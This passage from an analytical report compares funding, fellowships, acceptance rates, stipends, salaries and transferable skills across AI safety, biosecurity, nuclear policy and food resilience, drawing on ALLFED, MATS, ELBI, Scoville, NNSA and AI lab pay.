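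People in the field also disagree about whether young people are interested. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, told Politico that they care less about nuclear threats than about other existential ones. A reply published by the European Leadership Network calls this view misinformed and mentions limited funding among the things that hold young people back. Persbo and Seyle argue partly the reverse, that a lack of new people and ideas helped cause the funding crisis. Both could be true, since a field that can't pay newcomers runs short of new ideas and then looks less worth funding. But a lack of interest can't be the main limit, because *Reimagining security for a more humane and resilient future* reports that more than 250 people applied for 20 places in the first two cohorts of one nuclear fellowship.

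### ALLFED after its budget cut

ALLFED's shortage is easier to explain, because it had trained staff and lost them. For years most of its money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At the end of 2024 it learned that it would get far less, because the fund was moving towards AI safety. ALLFED's co-founder Denkenberger explained this in *ALLFED emergency appeal* and asked for $800,000 over 2025 to avoid cutting the budget in half. The appeal evidently raised too little, and ALLFED reduced its team in June 2025.

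The sums are small. Grantable's *Allfed Institute*, which compiles American tax filings, records $2.6 million in grants to ALLFED over 2023 and 2024, or about $1.3 million a year. ALLFED puts the cost of a full-time researcher, with support, at about $80,000. At that rate, $1.3 million would pay for 16 people. This is only a rough guide to ALLFED's payroll, since it has other costs and other donors, and many of its team are volunteers.

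By November 2025 ALLFED needed around $400,000, on top of what it expected from major funders, to keep its core team and most important projects going for a year. Garcia (2025), in *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*, lists what it would do with more:

| Work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Plans to keep vital workers safe in an extreme pandemic | $80,000 |
| Research on surviving a nuclear war that also destroys industry | $80,000 |
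| A food resilience strategy for Australia | $90,000–130,000 |
| Preparedness across Southeast Asia | $90,000–140,000 |
| Policy on critical infrastructure in the European Union | $60,000–80,000 |
| Persuading lamp makers to back air-quality standards that would need ultraviolet light | $80,000–120,000 |
| Student projects on converting cars to supply power | $30,000 |
| Growing crops in a chamber that simulates nuclear winter | $100,000 |
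| A larger trial of nuclear-winter crops | $200,000–600,000 |

The amounts in the table total $0.8 million to $1.4 million, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team expected to give away in 2026. ALLFED also wants to design backup communications and transport for a world without electricity, so planning for several kinds of collapse depends on the same small budget.

By the funder's test, ALLFED is clearly not short of people. It would have little use for an excellent applicant who needed a salary unless it had another $80,000, and it already knows people who can do the work, including some it had to let go. The economist's test hardly applies, because ALLFED has no advertised post to fill. If its income doubled, it might find that $80,000, which has to cover support as well as pay, isn't enough to attract experienced engineers. It still asks for volunteers, including board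 members, so people who don't need to be paid can be useful.

Garcia's explanation is that most funders of catastrophic-risk work have moved to AI safety, AI policy and biological risks from AI, while others are trying to fill the gap that American aid cuts left in global health. Coefficient Giving has never funded ALLFED, and its teams decided in 2025, without saying why, that there wasn't a fit. They may think the work is less valuable than ALLFED does. Denkenberger argues that an extra dollar for resilience is competitive with one for AI safety. Nuño Sempere, who evaluated several such organisations, disagreed strongly with ALLFED's estimates of its own impact, though he found the case for having some organisation in this area relatively solid. So even if ALLFED considers itself short of money, funders haven't necessarily made a mistake.

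Later in 2025, however, Longview gave ALLFED a significant grant for its campaign to pause American biofuel production in a food emergency, as Garcia and colleagues report. ALLFED also finished a study for Singapore's food agency on how global disasters could affect the country's imports. Elsewhere, the nuclear consortium gave the University of Wisconsin–Madison $491,000 to model the effects of nuclear war, and companies such as Solar Foods are developing food that needs no farmland. Hiring at those companies depends on whether people will buy the food in ordinary years, so it isn't a good measure of demand for disaster planners.

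### Raising money for a new post

When a field has people but no jobs for them, somebody who can raise money may be more useful than another applicant. Denkenberger and Ray Taylor, for example, founded ALLFED in 2017 because no other organisation was working on how to feed people after a global catastrophe. It later hired researchers and operations staff, who would otherwise have had no such employer to apply to. But most of those jobs depended on one funder, and about half of them disappeared when the funder changed its priorities. ALLFED's history is also weak evidence of what a recent graduate could do alone.

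In nuclear policy, a newcomer could seek funding from the consortium. Its second round offered small grants of $50,000 to $200,000 for up to two years and encouraged early-career people to apply, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026). The call gives $60,000 as an example of a researcher's annual salary. Two years at that salary, plus the maximum 15% for overheads, comes to $138,000, so one person could in principle fund their own job with a small grant.

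A newcomer's application would be unlikely to succeed. All 12 winners in the first round were organisations, including well-known think tanks and universities. Applicants to the second call are asked which decision-makers their project will influence and what relationships their institution already has with them, and few newcomers have such relationships. Support for doctoral theses is a low priority. Decisions were due in late 2026. Persuading an established organisation to include a junior post in its bid may be more realistic, particularly as one of the call's three themes covers expertise and training.

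The choice of subject probably matters too. Gross recalls that after the Cold War, arms control scholars who began working on how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons kept their funding, while the wider field shrank. Three of the consortium's first 12 grants, worth a quarter of the money, concern nuclear weapons or escalation in outer space.

A new post also adds less than it seems to if the money would otherwise have gone to someone else in the same field. A newcomer who wins $138,000 from the consortium has probably taken it from another nuclear project. But if someone raises $80,000 for ALLFED from a relative who would not otherwise have donated it, the field gains a researcher.

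## Fellowships in biosecurity and nuclear policy compared with those in AI safety

Biosecurity and nuclear fellowships also turn away most applicants. Those with published figures accept about 3% to 20%, compared with 5.7% at MATS in summer 2026. But they have far fewer places, and many of these are only for people who already have a job or a higher degree, or for American citizens. Many of the people MATS rejects therefore couldn't apply for them.

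### Biosecurity programmes

The best-documented biosecurity fellowship is the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI). Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that ELBI accepted 25 of more than 270 applicants for 2026, or about 9%. The fellowship is part-time, with three workshops of several days each and some networking events over the year. About ten of the 25 fellows work for governments, the European Commission or the World Health Organization, and others come from organisations such as RAND, SecureBio and GovAI.

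Applicants to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship* (ELBI) need a master's degree or doctorate, a place on a doctoral programme, or three years' professional experience in a related field. ELBI is therefore closer to professional development than to an entry programme. It is open to people from any country not under American embargoes or sanctions. Maximilian Görlitz is listed both as a 2026 ELBI fellow and as a mentor for Pivotal's new biodefence fellowship.

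Pivotal's programme is much more like an AI safety fellowship. The first round, planned for August to October 2026, was to offer at least 20 people nine weeks of mentored projects in London. Anyone aged 18 or over could apply, with or without a background in biology. Pivotal listed 17 mentors, so there would have been slightly more than one fellow per mentor, about the same as at MATS.

Pivotal hasn't published how many people applied. It offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a candidate it then accepted, and it said the talent gap was so large that even one cohort would matter a lot. The payment suggests that Pivotal wanted more strong candidates, but it doesn't show that few people applied.

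Other programmes are for people further into their careers. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security institute, runs a biodefence bootcamp for people with at least ten years' professional or advanced academic experience. It has an online course and two and a half days in the United States, and gives priority to citizens of NATO countries and four Indo-Pacific partners, according to *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)*. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Strengthening Biological Threat Reduction Capabilities Across Africa Fellowship Announcement* advertises at least five places for professionals in Africa with five years' postgraduate experience. Fellows spend up to half their time on the programme for a year, and their employers must agree to this in writing.

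ELBI, Pivotal and Brown together offer about 50 places a year, and only Pivotal's 20 are open to complete beginners. Those 50 places equal about a third of the 160 people Bakerlee counts in biosecurity. AI safety fellowships will turn out about twice as many people in 2026 as the 1,100 usually counted in AI safety. For biosecurity to match that ratio, the biosecurity projects inside AI safety programmes would have to supply roughly another 250 to 300 places a year, or 60 to 80 if AI safety really has 3,000 people. This supports Abbey's complaint that too few programmes specialise in biosecurity.

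### Nuclear programmes

The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship pays recent graduates to work full-time at a think tank or campaign group in Washington for six to nine months. It is about as hard to get into as Pivotal's AI safety fellowship. *EAs interested in US policy*, a guide written for the 2023 rounds, puts the acceptance rate below 3%. According to the guide, there are two rounds a year, each with more than 100 applications and at most four or five fellows. It also counts 36 fellows over five years, an average of 3.6 per round, so a rate below 3% would mean more than 120 applications per round.

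It is unclear how many of those applicants want to work on nuclear weapons, because the Scoville Fellowship's *Application Information* also lists climate and security, peacebuilding, pandemics and AI as subjects.

According to the guide, organisations that host Scoville fellows may have no regular openings but will almost always take a fellow, because they get "free labor". Fellows who want to stay have to win a permanent post separately.

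The NNSA, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has by far the largest programme. Its fellows work full-time for a year, mostly in the agency's offices. PNNL, the government laboratory that runs the fellowship, reports 65 fellows from 333 applicants, or 20%, in its *National Nuclear Security Administration Graduate Fellowship Program Class of 2024–2025 Annual Report*. The next class had 72 fellows from more than 650 applicants, or about 11%.

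Only some of these fellows work on preventing a catastrophe. In the 2024–25 class, one reviewed export licences for technology that could help another country build a bomb, and another worked on detecting nuclear smuggling. Others helped produce lithium and plutonium parts for American warheads. About 70% of the class later took jobs connected with national security, a broad category that includes weapons laboratories and their contractors.

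The Stanton fellowships support a very small number of nuclear security scholars at several institutions. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, awards up to two a year, only to American citizens at postdoctoral level, according to its *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship*. RAND also awards up to two, and Texas A&M University had two fellows in 2025–26, according to NSSPI's *Texas A&M Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Participate in 2025 Fellows Meeting*. MIT also takes doctoral students, but they must submit at least three finished dissertation chapters, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program*. None of the four seems to publish its number of applicants.

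There are two small signs that the more senior nuclear fellowships sometimes lack suitable candidates. CFR's roster of past fellows shows that it selected nobody for 2021–22. The Nuclear Security Working Group, which places up to four American citizens in congressional offices for a year, extended its deadline to 19 December 2025 for fellowships starting in January, according to *The NSWG Congressional Fellowship*. It would have had little reason to do so if it already had plenty of good applicants. But neither organisation gives its reasons. CFR's preferred candidate could have withdrawn, and the Working Group could have had administrative delays.

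The table compares the programmes with the most complete information. The Scoville figures are from about 2022.

| Programme | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Time | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBI, 2026 | 25 | 270+ | 9% | Part-time, three workshops | People with a higher degree, doctoral students, or three years' experience |
| Pivotal biodefence, 2026 | 20+ planned | Unpublished | Unknown | Nine weeks | Anyone 18 or over |
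| Scoville | About 7 a year | 100+ per round | Under 3% | Full-time, 6–9 months | Recent graduates, mostly American |
| NNSA, 2024–25 | 65 | 333 | 20% | Full-time, one year | People with or studying for a graduate degree |
| NNSA, 2025–26 | 72 | 650+ | 11% | Full-time, one year | As above, plus bachelor's graduates |
| Stanton at CFR | Up to 2 a year | Unpublished | Unknown | One year | American postdoctoral scholars |
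| MATS, summer 2026 | 126 offers | 2,203 | 5.7% | Full-time, about ten weeks | Anyone 18 or over |

### How eligibility rules affect the number of applicants

ELBI had 270 applicants and MATS had 2,203, but ELBI's rules exclude most students and recent graduates. If one in eight of MATS's applicants met those rules, MATS would have had about 275 eligible applicants, about as many as ELBI. Nobody has published the real share, but a fifth of MATS's fellows don't have a bachelor's degree and so would be ineligible for Scoville.

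The NNSA fellowship's acceptance rate fell by almost half after the programme relaxed its eligibility rules. The class of 2025–26 was the first to include people with only a bachelor's degree, and the number of applicants nearly doubled while the number of places rose by only 11%. The lower acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that nuclear security had become much more popular.

The rule change probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because applications had already grown by 40% the year before. If they had grown by 40% again without it, the total would have been about 466, so the new rule would account for about 184 applications, a little over a quarter of them all. The federal job cuts of 2025 probably didn't cause the increase. Applications for the 2027–28 class opened ten months before the start date, and if the 2025–26 class followed the same timetable, people applied in the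 second half of 2024, before the cuts.

The extra applicants didn't lead to many extra interviews. PNNL reports more than 500 interviews for the first of these classes and nearly 520 for the second. Many of the new applicants may have been weak, or the agency's staff may have had no time to interview more people. In either case, the larger pool is poor evidence of how many more people the agency would have wanted to hire.

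Citizenship matters more in nuclear policy than in biosecurity. Applicants for the next NNSA class must be American citizens, according to PNNL's *NNSA Graduate Fellowship Program*. Scoville prefers citizens and accepts foreigners only if they already live in the United States and have permission to work there, according to the Scoville Fellowship's *Eligibility*. MATS takes people of any nationality and arranges American visas for those who need them. A British or Indian applicant rejected by MATS could try Pivotal's biodefence fellowship but has almost no chance of joining these nuclear programmes.

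Long application forms probably put people off too. ELBI asks for a personal statement, an essay of up to 1,000 words, two letters of recommendation and a short video. Scoville requires two essays, two letters and official university transcripts. MATS says applying takes one to two hours, though later stages take much longer. Mildly interested people are more likely to fill in the MATS form, which raises the number of applicants and lowers the acceptance rate without adding many serious candidates.

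### Biosecurity tracks inside AI safety programmes

A better comparison would vary only the subject and keep the rules, location, length and application form the same. Three AI safety programmes have come close to this by adding biosecurity.

MATS opened a biosecurity track in autumn 2026, on the same terms as its other tracks. Applicants could choose as many tracks as they liked, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. In its description of the track, MATS says AI models are getting better at helping people with laboratory work, and asks for projects that could make a difference within six to twelve months. Some mentors test how much AI helps novices in the laboratory, and others work on screening orders for synthetic DNA. One group, which works on protective equipment and improvised shelters, wants fellows who will contact companies, build prototypes and perhaps start an organisation. These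 fellows sound very similar to the project owners Bakerlee is looking for.

The track also shows how few biosecurity mentors there are. Jacob Swett of Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that works on physical defences, mentors both here and at Pivotal, whose fellowship ended the week MATS's began. Swett asks for some technical background but not for experience in biosecurity, according to his MATS page, *Jacob Swett*.

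MATS kept its biosecurity track for the winter 2027 cohort and featured it in the call for applications, alongside founding and policy. Applications closed on 6 September, three weeks before the first biosecurity fellows started, so MATS can't have based the decision on how well they did. It would already have known how many people had applied in June. MATS may have featured the track because too few people applied, or because it considers the subject important.

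No applicant numbers for the biosecurity track seem to be public. Figures for the summer 2026 tracks, which MATS does publish, show what they could reveal:

| Track chosen | Applicants per offer | Applicants ranked by a mentor, per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 16 | 1.4 |
| Technical governance | 19 | 1.3 |
| Theory | 19 | 2.1 |
| Policy and strategy | 26 | 1.8 |
| Compute infrastructure | 46 | 2.3 |

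Compute infrastructure had by far the most applicants per offer, but mentors ranked only 14 of the 277 people who chose it. A biosecurity track could likewise have 30 applicants for every place and still have too few whom its mentors wanted. These ratios are also hard to interpret because applicants chose 1.6 tracks on average.

The most useful numbers would be how many people chose only biosecurity, how many fellows biosecurity mentors had room for and how many applicants those mentors ranked. If they had room for ten and ranked six, that would be good evidence of a shortage of suitable newcomers, but if they ranked 25, the main limit would be the number of places. The total number of applicants would be weaker evidence. MATS is known for AI safety, so a low total could mean that many biologists have never heard of it, and a high total could consist largely of AI safety applicants who also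 selected biosecurity.

ERA set up a separate programme with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub instead of adding a track, which could produce clearer applicant figures. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes eight weeks of full-time research, open to any adult. According to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub*, the organisers later advertised a summer 2026 round, aimed partly at doctoral students and professionals from neighbouring fields. ERA doesn't seem to have published how many people applied to either round.

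ERA's history suggests that some of the other fields are harder for newcomers to enter. When it narrowed its main fellowship to AI in 2024, ERA said that early-career people seemed to have a better chance of making a difference in AI organisations than in well-established fields such as nuclear policy or climate change. Its evidence was thin. Four of the six former fellows it highlighted had continued in AI safety, but ERA had chosen those six itself and admitted that their stories gave little information about fellows from other fields. Its main fellowship still has only AI tracks for winter 2027.

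SPAR may have the best data. It accepted biosecurity projects for the first time in its spring 2026 round, and it counts applications to each project. It could compare applications to biosecurity and AI safety projects that ran at the same time and required similar hours. But SPAR also puts a badge on projects with fewer applications, and says these can fill up fast once people notice the badge. To measure applicants' original preferences, SPAR would need to use the counts from before the badges appeared.

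## How pay and prestige steer early-career choices

Pay differs much more between AI companies and non-profits than between AI safety and biosecurity. MATS pays its biosecurity fellows the same stipend as its AI safety fellows, and some biosecurity non-profits offer nearly as much as some AI safety ones. Low pay is therefore a weak explanation for a lack of people in biosecurity, although people who learn machine learning for AI safety can fall back on very well-paid jobs elsewhere. Nuclear policy and resilience seem to pay less than AI safety.

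### Stipends

Anthropic offered its fellows $3,850 a week for cohorts starting in May and July 2026. That is a little over $65,000 in four months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. MATS paid $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 and will pay $6,400 in winter 2027. The table converts these and other stipends to weekly amounts, assuming a 40-hour week and $1.33 to the pound. It counts a MATS month as four weeks because the program paid $15,000 for twelve weeks in summer 2026.

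| Programme | Field | Cash per week | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR internship, autumn 2026 | AI safety | $6,000 | Meals at the office |
| Anthropic fellowship, 2026 | AI safety | $3,850 | Some benefits |
| MATS, winter 2027 | AI safety and biosecurity | $1,600 | Housing, meals, travel |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | AI safety and biosecurity | $1,250 | Housing, meals, travel |
| Pivotal biodefence, 2026 | Biosecurity | $890–1,180 | Accommodation support, travel, weekday meals |
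| Scoville, 2026 | Nuclear and security policy | $990 | Moving costs, help with health insurance |

MATS's housing and meals would have had to be worth $2,600 a week in autumn 2026 to close the pay gap with Anthropic, which is implausible even in Berkeley. In London, Anthropic pays its fellows £2,310 a week, about three times what Pivotal pays its biodefence fellows (£6,000 to £8,000 for nine weeks). But MATS's autumn stipend was only slightly above the top of Pivotal's range, so most of the difference between Anthropic's and Pivotal's pay comes from Anthropic being an AI company, not from AI safety paying more than biodefence.

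METR is an exception among non-profits. Its *Platform Engineer, Intern* role pays $150 an hour for nearly four months, though the interns are employees who help run its testing platform.

The length of support matters too. MATS pays $7,680 a month during an extension of six to twelve months, and more than 80% of fellows who apply for one get it. A winter 2027 fellow who stayed for the full extension would receive about $111,000 over fifteen months. Pivotal offers at most two extra months.

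### Salaries at non-profits

Few of these organisations advertise jobs that a new graduate could easily get, so this table includes some more experienced roles.

| Job | Field | Location | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, member of technical staff | AI safety | Berkeley | $286,000–503,000 |
| Center for AI Safety, research scientist | AI safety | San Francisco | $170,000–220,000 |
| BlueDot Impact, biosecurity specialist | Biosecurity | San Francisco | $150,000–225,000 |
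| Blueprint Biosecurity, researcher | Biosecurity | Washington or remote | $127,000–162,000 |
| SecureBio, genomic biosecurity scientist | Biosecurity | Cambridge, Massachusetts | $110,000–140,000 |
| FAR.AI, finance analyst | AI safety | Berkeley | $100,000–130,000 |
| SecureBio, software engineer | Biosecurity and AI safety | Remote | $70,000–115,000 |
| SecureBio, research associate | Biosecurity | Cambridge, Massachusetts | $70,000–85,000 |

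The fairest comparison is probably between research jobs at the Center for AI Safety and Blueprint Biosecurity. The midpoint of the Center for AI Safety's salary range is 35% above Blueprint's. Part of this gap must reflect the cost of living in San Francisco, and Blueprint also pays 10% of salary into a pension. BlueDot Impact advertised a biosecurity job in San Francisco at what it called "not standard nonprofit rates", and the midpoint of that range is only 4% below the Center for AI Safety's, though the job is a senior one.

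The pay gap within AI safety is much larger. The midpoint of the salary range METR (2026) advertises is twice the Center for AI Safety's, and METR is open to paying exceptional researchers far more than its stated maximum. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, offers a *Finance Analyst* less than Blueprint offers a researcher. Someone who chooses AI safety for the money could easily earn less than they would in biosecurity.

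Engineers have the strongest financial reason to prefer METR. Knowing Inspect, a tool for testing AI models, is an advantage for applicants to both SecureBio's *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity* job and METR's internship. The SecureBio job pays at most about $55 an hour, a little over a third of what METR pays an intern. SecureBio may pay more now, since its senior cloud engineer can earn up to $220,000.

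Laboratory work pays even less. Effective Altruism's Opportunities Board lists the SecureBio research associate job, which involves processing wastewater and nasal swabs. It also listed a part-time Synthetic Biology Associate job for undergraduates and recent graduates at $30 an hour, a fifth of what METR pays interns.

Biosecurity pay is rising, at least at one organisation. Blueprint Biosecurity advertised a *Researcher/Senior Researcher* job at $90,000 to $120,000 in April 2025, and by August 2026 the midpoint of its range for researchers was 38% higher. The jobs are not identical, and the earlier one was open to people anywhere in the world. METR's starting pay for research engineers has also risen, from $180,000 in an earlier advert to about $286,000 now.

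Nuclear policy and resilience have less to offer. The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship pays fellows the equivalent of $51,000 a year (*Scoville Peace Fellow*, 2026), 5% more than the year before. Published salaries for permanent junior jobs at nuclear think tanks are hard to find, but the nuclear consortium's example of $60,000 for a researcher suggests that staying in the field doesn't raise pay much.

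ALLFED's *U.S. Policy Engagement Specialist* offers somebody with managerial experience up to $80,000 for ten months, equivalent to $96,000 a year. Any extension depends on funding. ALLFED's *Chief Executive Officer (CEO)* (2026) offers $60 to $65 an hour, less than half what METR pays its interns.

### What AI companies pay

Anthropic's staff costs give a rough idea of pay at an AI company. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts them at $107,000 per worker each month. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* that share awards made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion and that the company had 5,300 staff. The remaining $0.6 billion comes to about $450,000 a year per person, including bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

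METR's salaries are similar to this cash figure, which fits its description of its pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity". The difference is in shares, which cost Anthropic an average of around $830,000 a year per employee. These averages include executives and staff at every level of seniority, so they are a poor guide to what a former fellow would earn.

Reports about the wealth of existing staff are an even worse guide to what new hires can expect. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives an average of $43.9 million per worker. That figure is the value of all shares linked to staff options and awards at the $83 listing price, divided by the number of employees. It doesn't subtract what people must pay to use their options. The average also hides large differences. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO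 is set to make the average employee worth* that at least 400 early hires will each have $100 million or more. Someone who joins in 2027 will get shares at a price that already reflects the company's growth.

Still, such figures may influence newcomers. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company, so its fellowship offers a real chance of this kind of pay. No biosecurity or nuclear fellowship offers an equivalent chance.

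### Machine-learning experience as a fallback

People who learn to program and run experiments on models for AI safety can use the same skills at a software company if no safety organisation hires them, which gives their training option value.

Suppose a safety job and a biosecurity job both pay $150,000, and a newcomer has a 20% chance of getting either. Someone who learns machine learning and fails can earn $200,000 in industry, while someone who learns a biosecurity specialism and fails can earn $100,000. Their expected pay is

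AI safety: 0.2 × $150,000 + 0.8 × $200,000 = $190,000

Biosecurity: 0.2 × $150,000 + 0.8 × $100,000 = $110,000

The whole difference comes from the fallback, and the biosecurity job would have to pay $550,000 to make up for it. More competition makes the fallback more important, because more people need it. If the chance of success falls to 10%, the gap grows from $80,000 to $90,000. Competition may therefore deter people from AI safety less than it would from a field with worse alternatives.

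The invented salaries exaggerate the point for some people. A software engineer who spends three months on biosecurity keeps their programming skills. And if AI agents keep reducing the need for junior engineers, as the employers Teichman interviewed expected, a rejected newcomer may not have an industry job to fall back on.

Applying doesn't provide the experience either. Most of the benefit goes to people who learn the skills beforehand or get a place. Anthropic accepts people without machine-learning experience, including physicists and mathematicians, and over 65% of its fellows have published work from the programme. They leave with experience that an ordinary AI employer would also value. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice to engineering students, lists tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems alongside the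 safety ones, which shows how close safety skills are to those used in other AI work.

Industry machine-learning jobs may be a good fallback for newcomers but bad for the field. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka argued that these jobs attract the most applicants because they are among the most prestigious and best-paid in the world, and that the companies offering them are largely responsible for the risk. He also expected young founders to drift into selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations promoting it. His reply answers the concern about founders, but not the one about people who take ordinary jobs at AI companies.

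The pay in fallback jobs such as machine-learning engineering also can't explain the largest known applicant pool. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 for governance research, which does little to qualify anyone as a machine-learning engineer. Stipends aren't necessary to attract many applicants either, since SPAR's unpaid projects drew 6,000 applications in one round, though some of those applicants may have seen SPAR as a step towards a well-paid job.

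### Status

Prestige is harder to measure than pay, and no survey seems to have compared the status of these fields. AI safety programmes can offer links to famous employers. MATS names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI near the start of its call for applications, before it mentions the stipend. OpenAI (2026) has started its own safety fellowship with OpenAI mentors and a stipend, though the announcement doesn't give the amount. A newcomer can put these names on a CV, and employers outside the field will recognise them, but few of those employers will have heard of SecureBio or ALLFED.

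Career advice adds to this visibility. 80,000 Hours turned its survey of AI safety leaders into a newsletter for job hunters, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025). USC's notice reached engineering students who may never have looked for work on catastrophic risk. But biosecurity jobs appear on many of the same specialist job boards, so committed applicants can find them. Visibility probably matters more for people who haven't heard of any of these fields.

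Kidd thinks that within AI safety, researchers get more status, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers than founders and the people who run training programmes, and that this pushes potential founders out. He offers no survey, but as evidence he points to well-known founders who also do research, such as Beth Barnes, and to 80,000 Hours' podcast, which he says mostly features founders of that type.

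The adverts fit the claim about pay, since a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety earns far more than a finance analyst at FAR.AI, but the same would be true at most technology companies. Habryka questioned the claim that founders lack status. He asked whether the central examples were the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI, who have high status. Kidd had non-profits such as Redwood and METR in mind. Habryka also thinks the best organisations came from people who wrote a lot and understood the problem well. If he is right, researchers deserve some of the respect they get.

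If Kidd is right, the effect extends to biosecurity. Bakerlee wants people to own projects, and many who could do so come from the same community as AI safety applicants. A graduate who has learned to admire research papers may choose a fellowship that produces a paper over a year arranging mask manufacturing, even if the salary is the same.

### What people say they want

General surveys show that pay matters to graduates, but not that it decides the choice between these fields. In a 2026 survey of graduates by the CFA Institute, a body for finance professionals, half named salary as their main career driver (ThinkAdvisor, *Finance voted top career choice of university students grads*, 2026). Applicants to catastrophic-risk fields presumably care less about money than the people who answered that survey.

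In IT Brew's *What top AI talent wants* (2025), a survey of 750 American AI professionals, 70% called job security very important, 68% cited a competitive salary and 67% valued work–life balance. The percentages are close because respondents didn't have to choose between these things. But if security matters as much as salary, ALLFED's ten-month contract and Scoville's six to nine months may deter people as much as the low pay does. A biosecurity funder could then attract more people by promising several years of support instead of a larger stipend.

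Higher pay also doesn't guarantee suitable applicants. METR still reports trouble hiring. In May 2026, the job site Jobera (2026) showed 16 open positions at the Center for AI Safety, with senior research salaries of up to $250,000. The adverts had been up for an average of 169 days, but the organisation may leave adverts up after filling a post or use one to hire several people.

### The belief that AI is the greater risk

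Many people may choose AI safety because they think AI is more dangerous than pandemics or nuclear war, or will become dangerous sooner. Those people would choose it even if every field paid the same.

Surveys of the effective altruism movement only partly support this explanation. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that in 2022, respondents rated AI risk and global poverty highest, with biosecurity close behind. Ratings of AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security had all risen in the preceding years. The gap between the ratings for AI risk and biosecurity looks too small to explain why the AI safety field is seven or more times as large.

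People can rate several causes highly but usually have only one career. If everybody rated AI risk 4.2 out of 5 and biosecurity 4.0, the averages would look similar, but everybody would still choose AI. The gap in ratings has also probably widened. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* describes diverging priorities in the 2024 survey. AI risk was one of only two causes whose ratings had risen since 2022, and nuclear security's rating had fallen since 2020.

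These respondents already belong to a movement that discusses catastrophic risks, so they may not resemble the thousands who apply to GovAI. The effects of belief, pay and attention are also hard to separate, because rapid progress in AI makes the risk seem nearer while also raising salaries and drawing news coverage. Belief and attention seem more likely than immediate pay to explain why people apply to GovAI and SPAR, though pay could easily matter more for engineers choosing between METR and SecureBio.

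MATS is well placed to ask applicants who chose only AI tracks why they left out biosecurity, which comes with the same stipend, housing and offices.

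## Which junior skills transfer to biosecurity, nuclear and resilience work

Some of the people AI safety programmes reject could do useful biosecurity work within a few months, particularly testing AI models for biological misuse. Few could fill the laboratory, government or leadership posts that people in biosecurity describe. They would have fewer opportunities in nuclear policy and resilience, mostly because of citizenship rules and a lack of money. Together, these fields could probably take about 100 people a year, or roughly 1% of the AI safety queue.

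### Two typical applicants

Two hypothetical applicants have just missed a place at MATS. One is a junior machine-learning engineer with a computer science degree and at most a year in a software job. She writes good Python and has run experiments on language models. The other is a junior AI policy researcher with a politics degree, who has written a couple of reports on AI regulation but never worked in government. Neither has studied biology since school.

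The table compares junior applicants' skills with the work available. The learning times are rough estimates, based mainly on job adverts and what mentors ask for.

| Work | Better suited | Carries over | Months to learn | Takes years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models for biological misuse | Engineer | Python, experiments on language models | Main biological threats, existing tests | Judging whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory |
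| Analysing sequencing data | Engineer | Programming, statistics, cloud computing | Standard bioinformatics tools | Designing laboratory methods, building very large systems |
| Biosecurity policy and threat assessment | Policy researcher | Writing, sceptical reasoning, knowledge of AI rules | DNA screening, disease surveillance | Government experience and contacts |
| Running biosecurity programmes | Either | Organising, commenting on drafts | The field's people and projects | Judging which research is worth doing |
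| Nuclear policy | Policy researcher | Writing, close reading of official documents | Treaties and arsenals | Officials' trust, often a security clearance |
| Food and infrastructure resilience | Either | Modelling, policy writing | Basic facts about crops and power grids | Mechanical or agricultural expertise |

### Testing AI models and analysing sequencing data

The engineer's closest match is a SecureBio job running biosecurity tests on new AI models. It requires one to two years of professional software engineering, basic statistics and the ability to work with unfamiliar code. A background in life sciences helps but isn't required, because the engineer makes sure the tests run properly and passes odd results to specialists. Someone who has tested models for deception has done much the same work with different questions, but a year or less of work experience might not be enough.

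MATS's *SecureBio AI* describes a mentor group that takes fellows for similar research. The group asks for biosecurity knowledge and language-model engineering skills, such as coordinating several AI agents, for its work on testing models and building safeguards. One suggested project would measure how much harmless knowledge a model loses when its developer removes dangerous biology knowledge. Another would compare the filters that AI companies use to block dangerous requests.

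The engineer could start coding for either project immediately. BlueDot Impact's 30-hour biosecurity course requires no biology and should be enough to follow the discussion. The course wouldn't qualify anyone to judge whether a model had given workable laboratory advice, but the mentor, Nelly Mak, has a doctorate on the animal hosts of viruses and could help with that.

Other jobs in the same area need both sets of skills in one person. The AI Security Institute, the British government's team for studying risks from advanced AI, advertised one in 2026. Its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* calls for hands-on experience with biological models, such as those that design proteins, and enough biology to judge their output. An engineer who has only used language models would probably need a further degree or several years in a biology group. Empllo's *Biological Safety Research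 Scientist*, a copy of an Anthropic advert, lists a doctorate in a subject such as molecular biology or virology as its first requirement.

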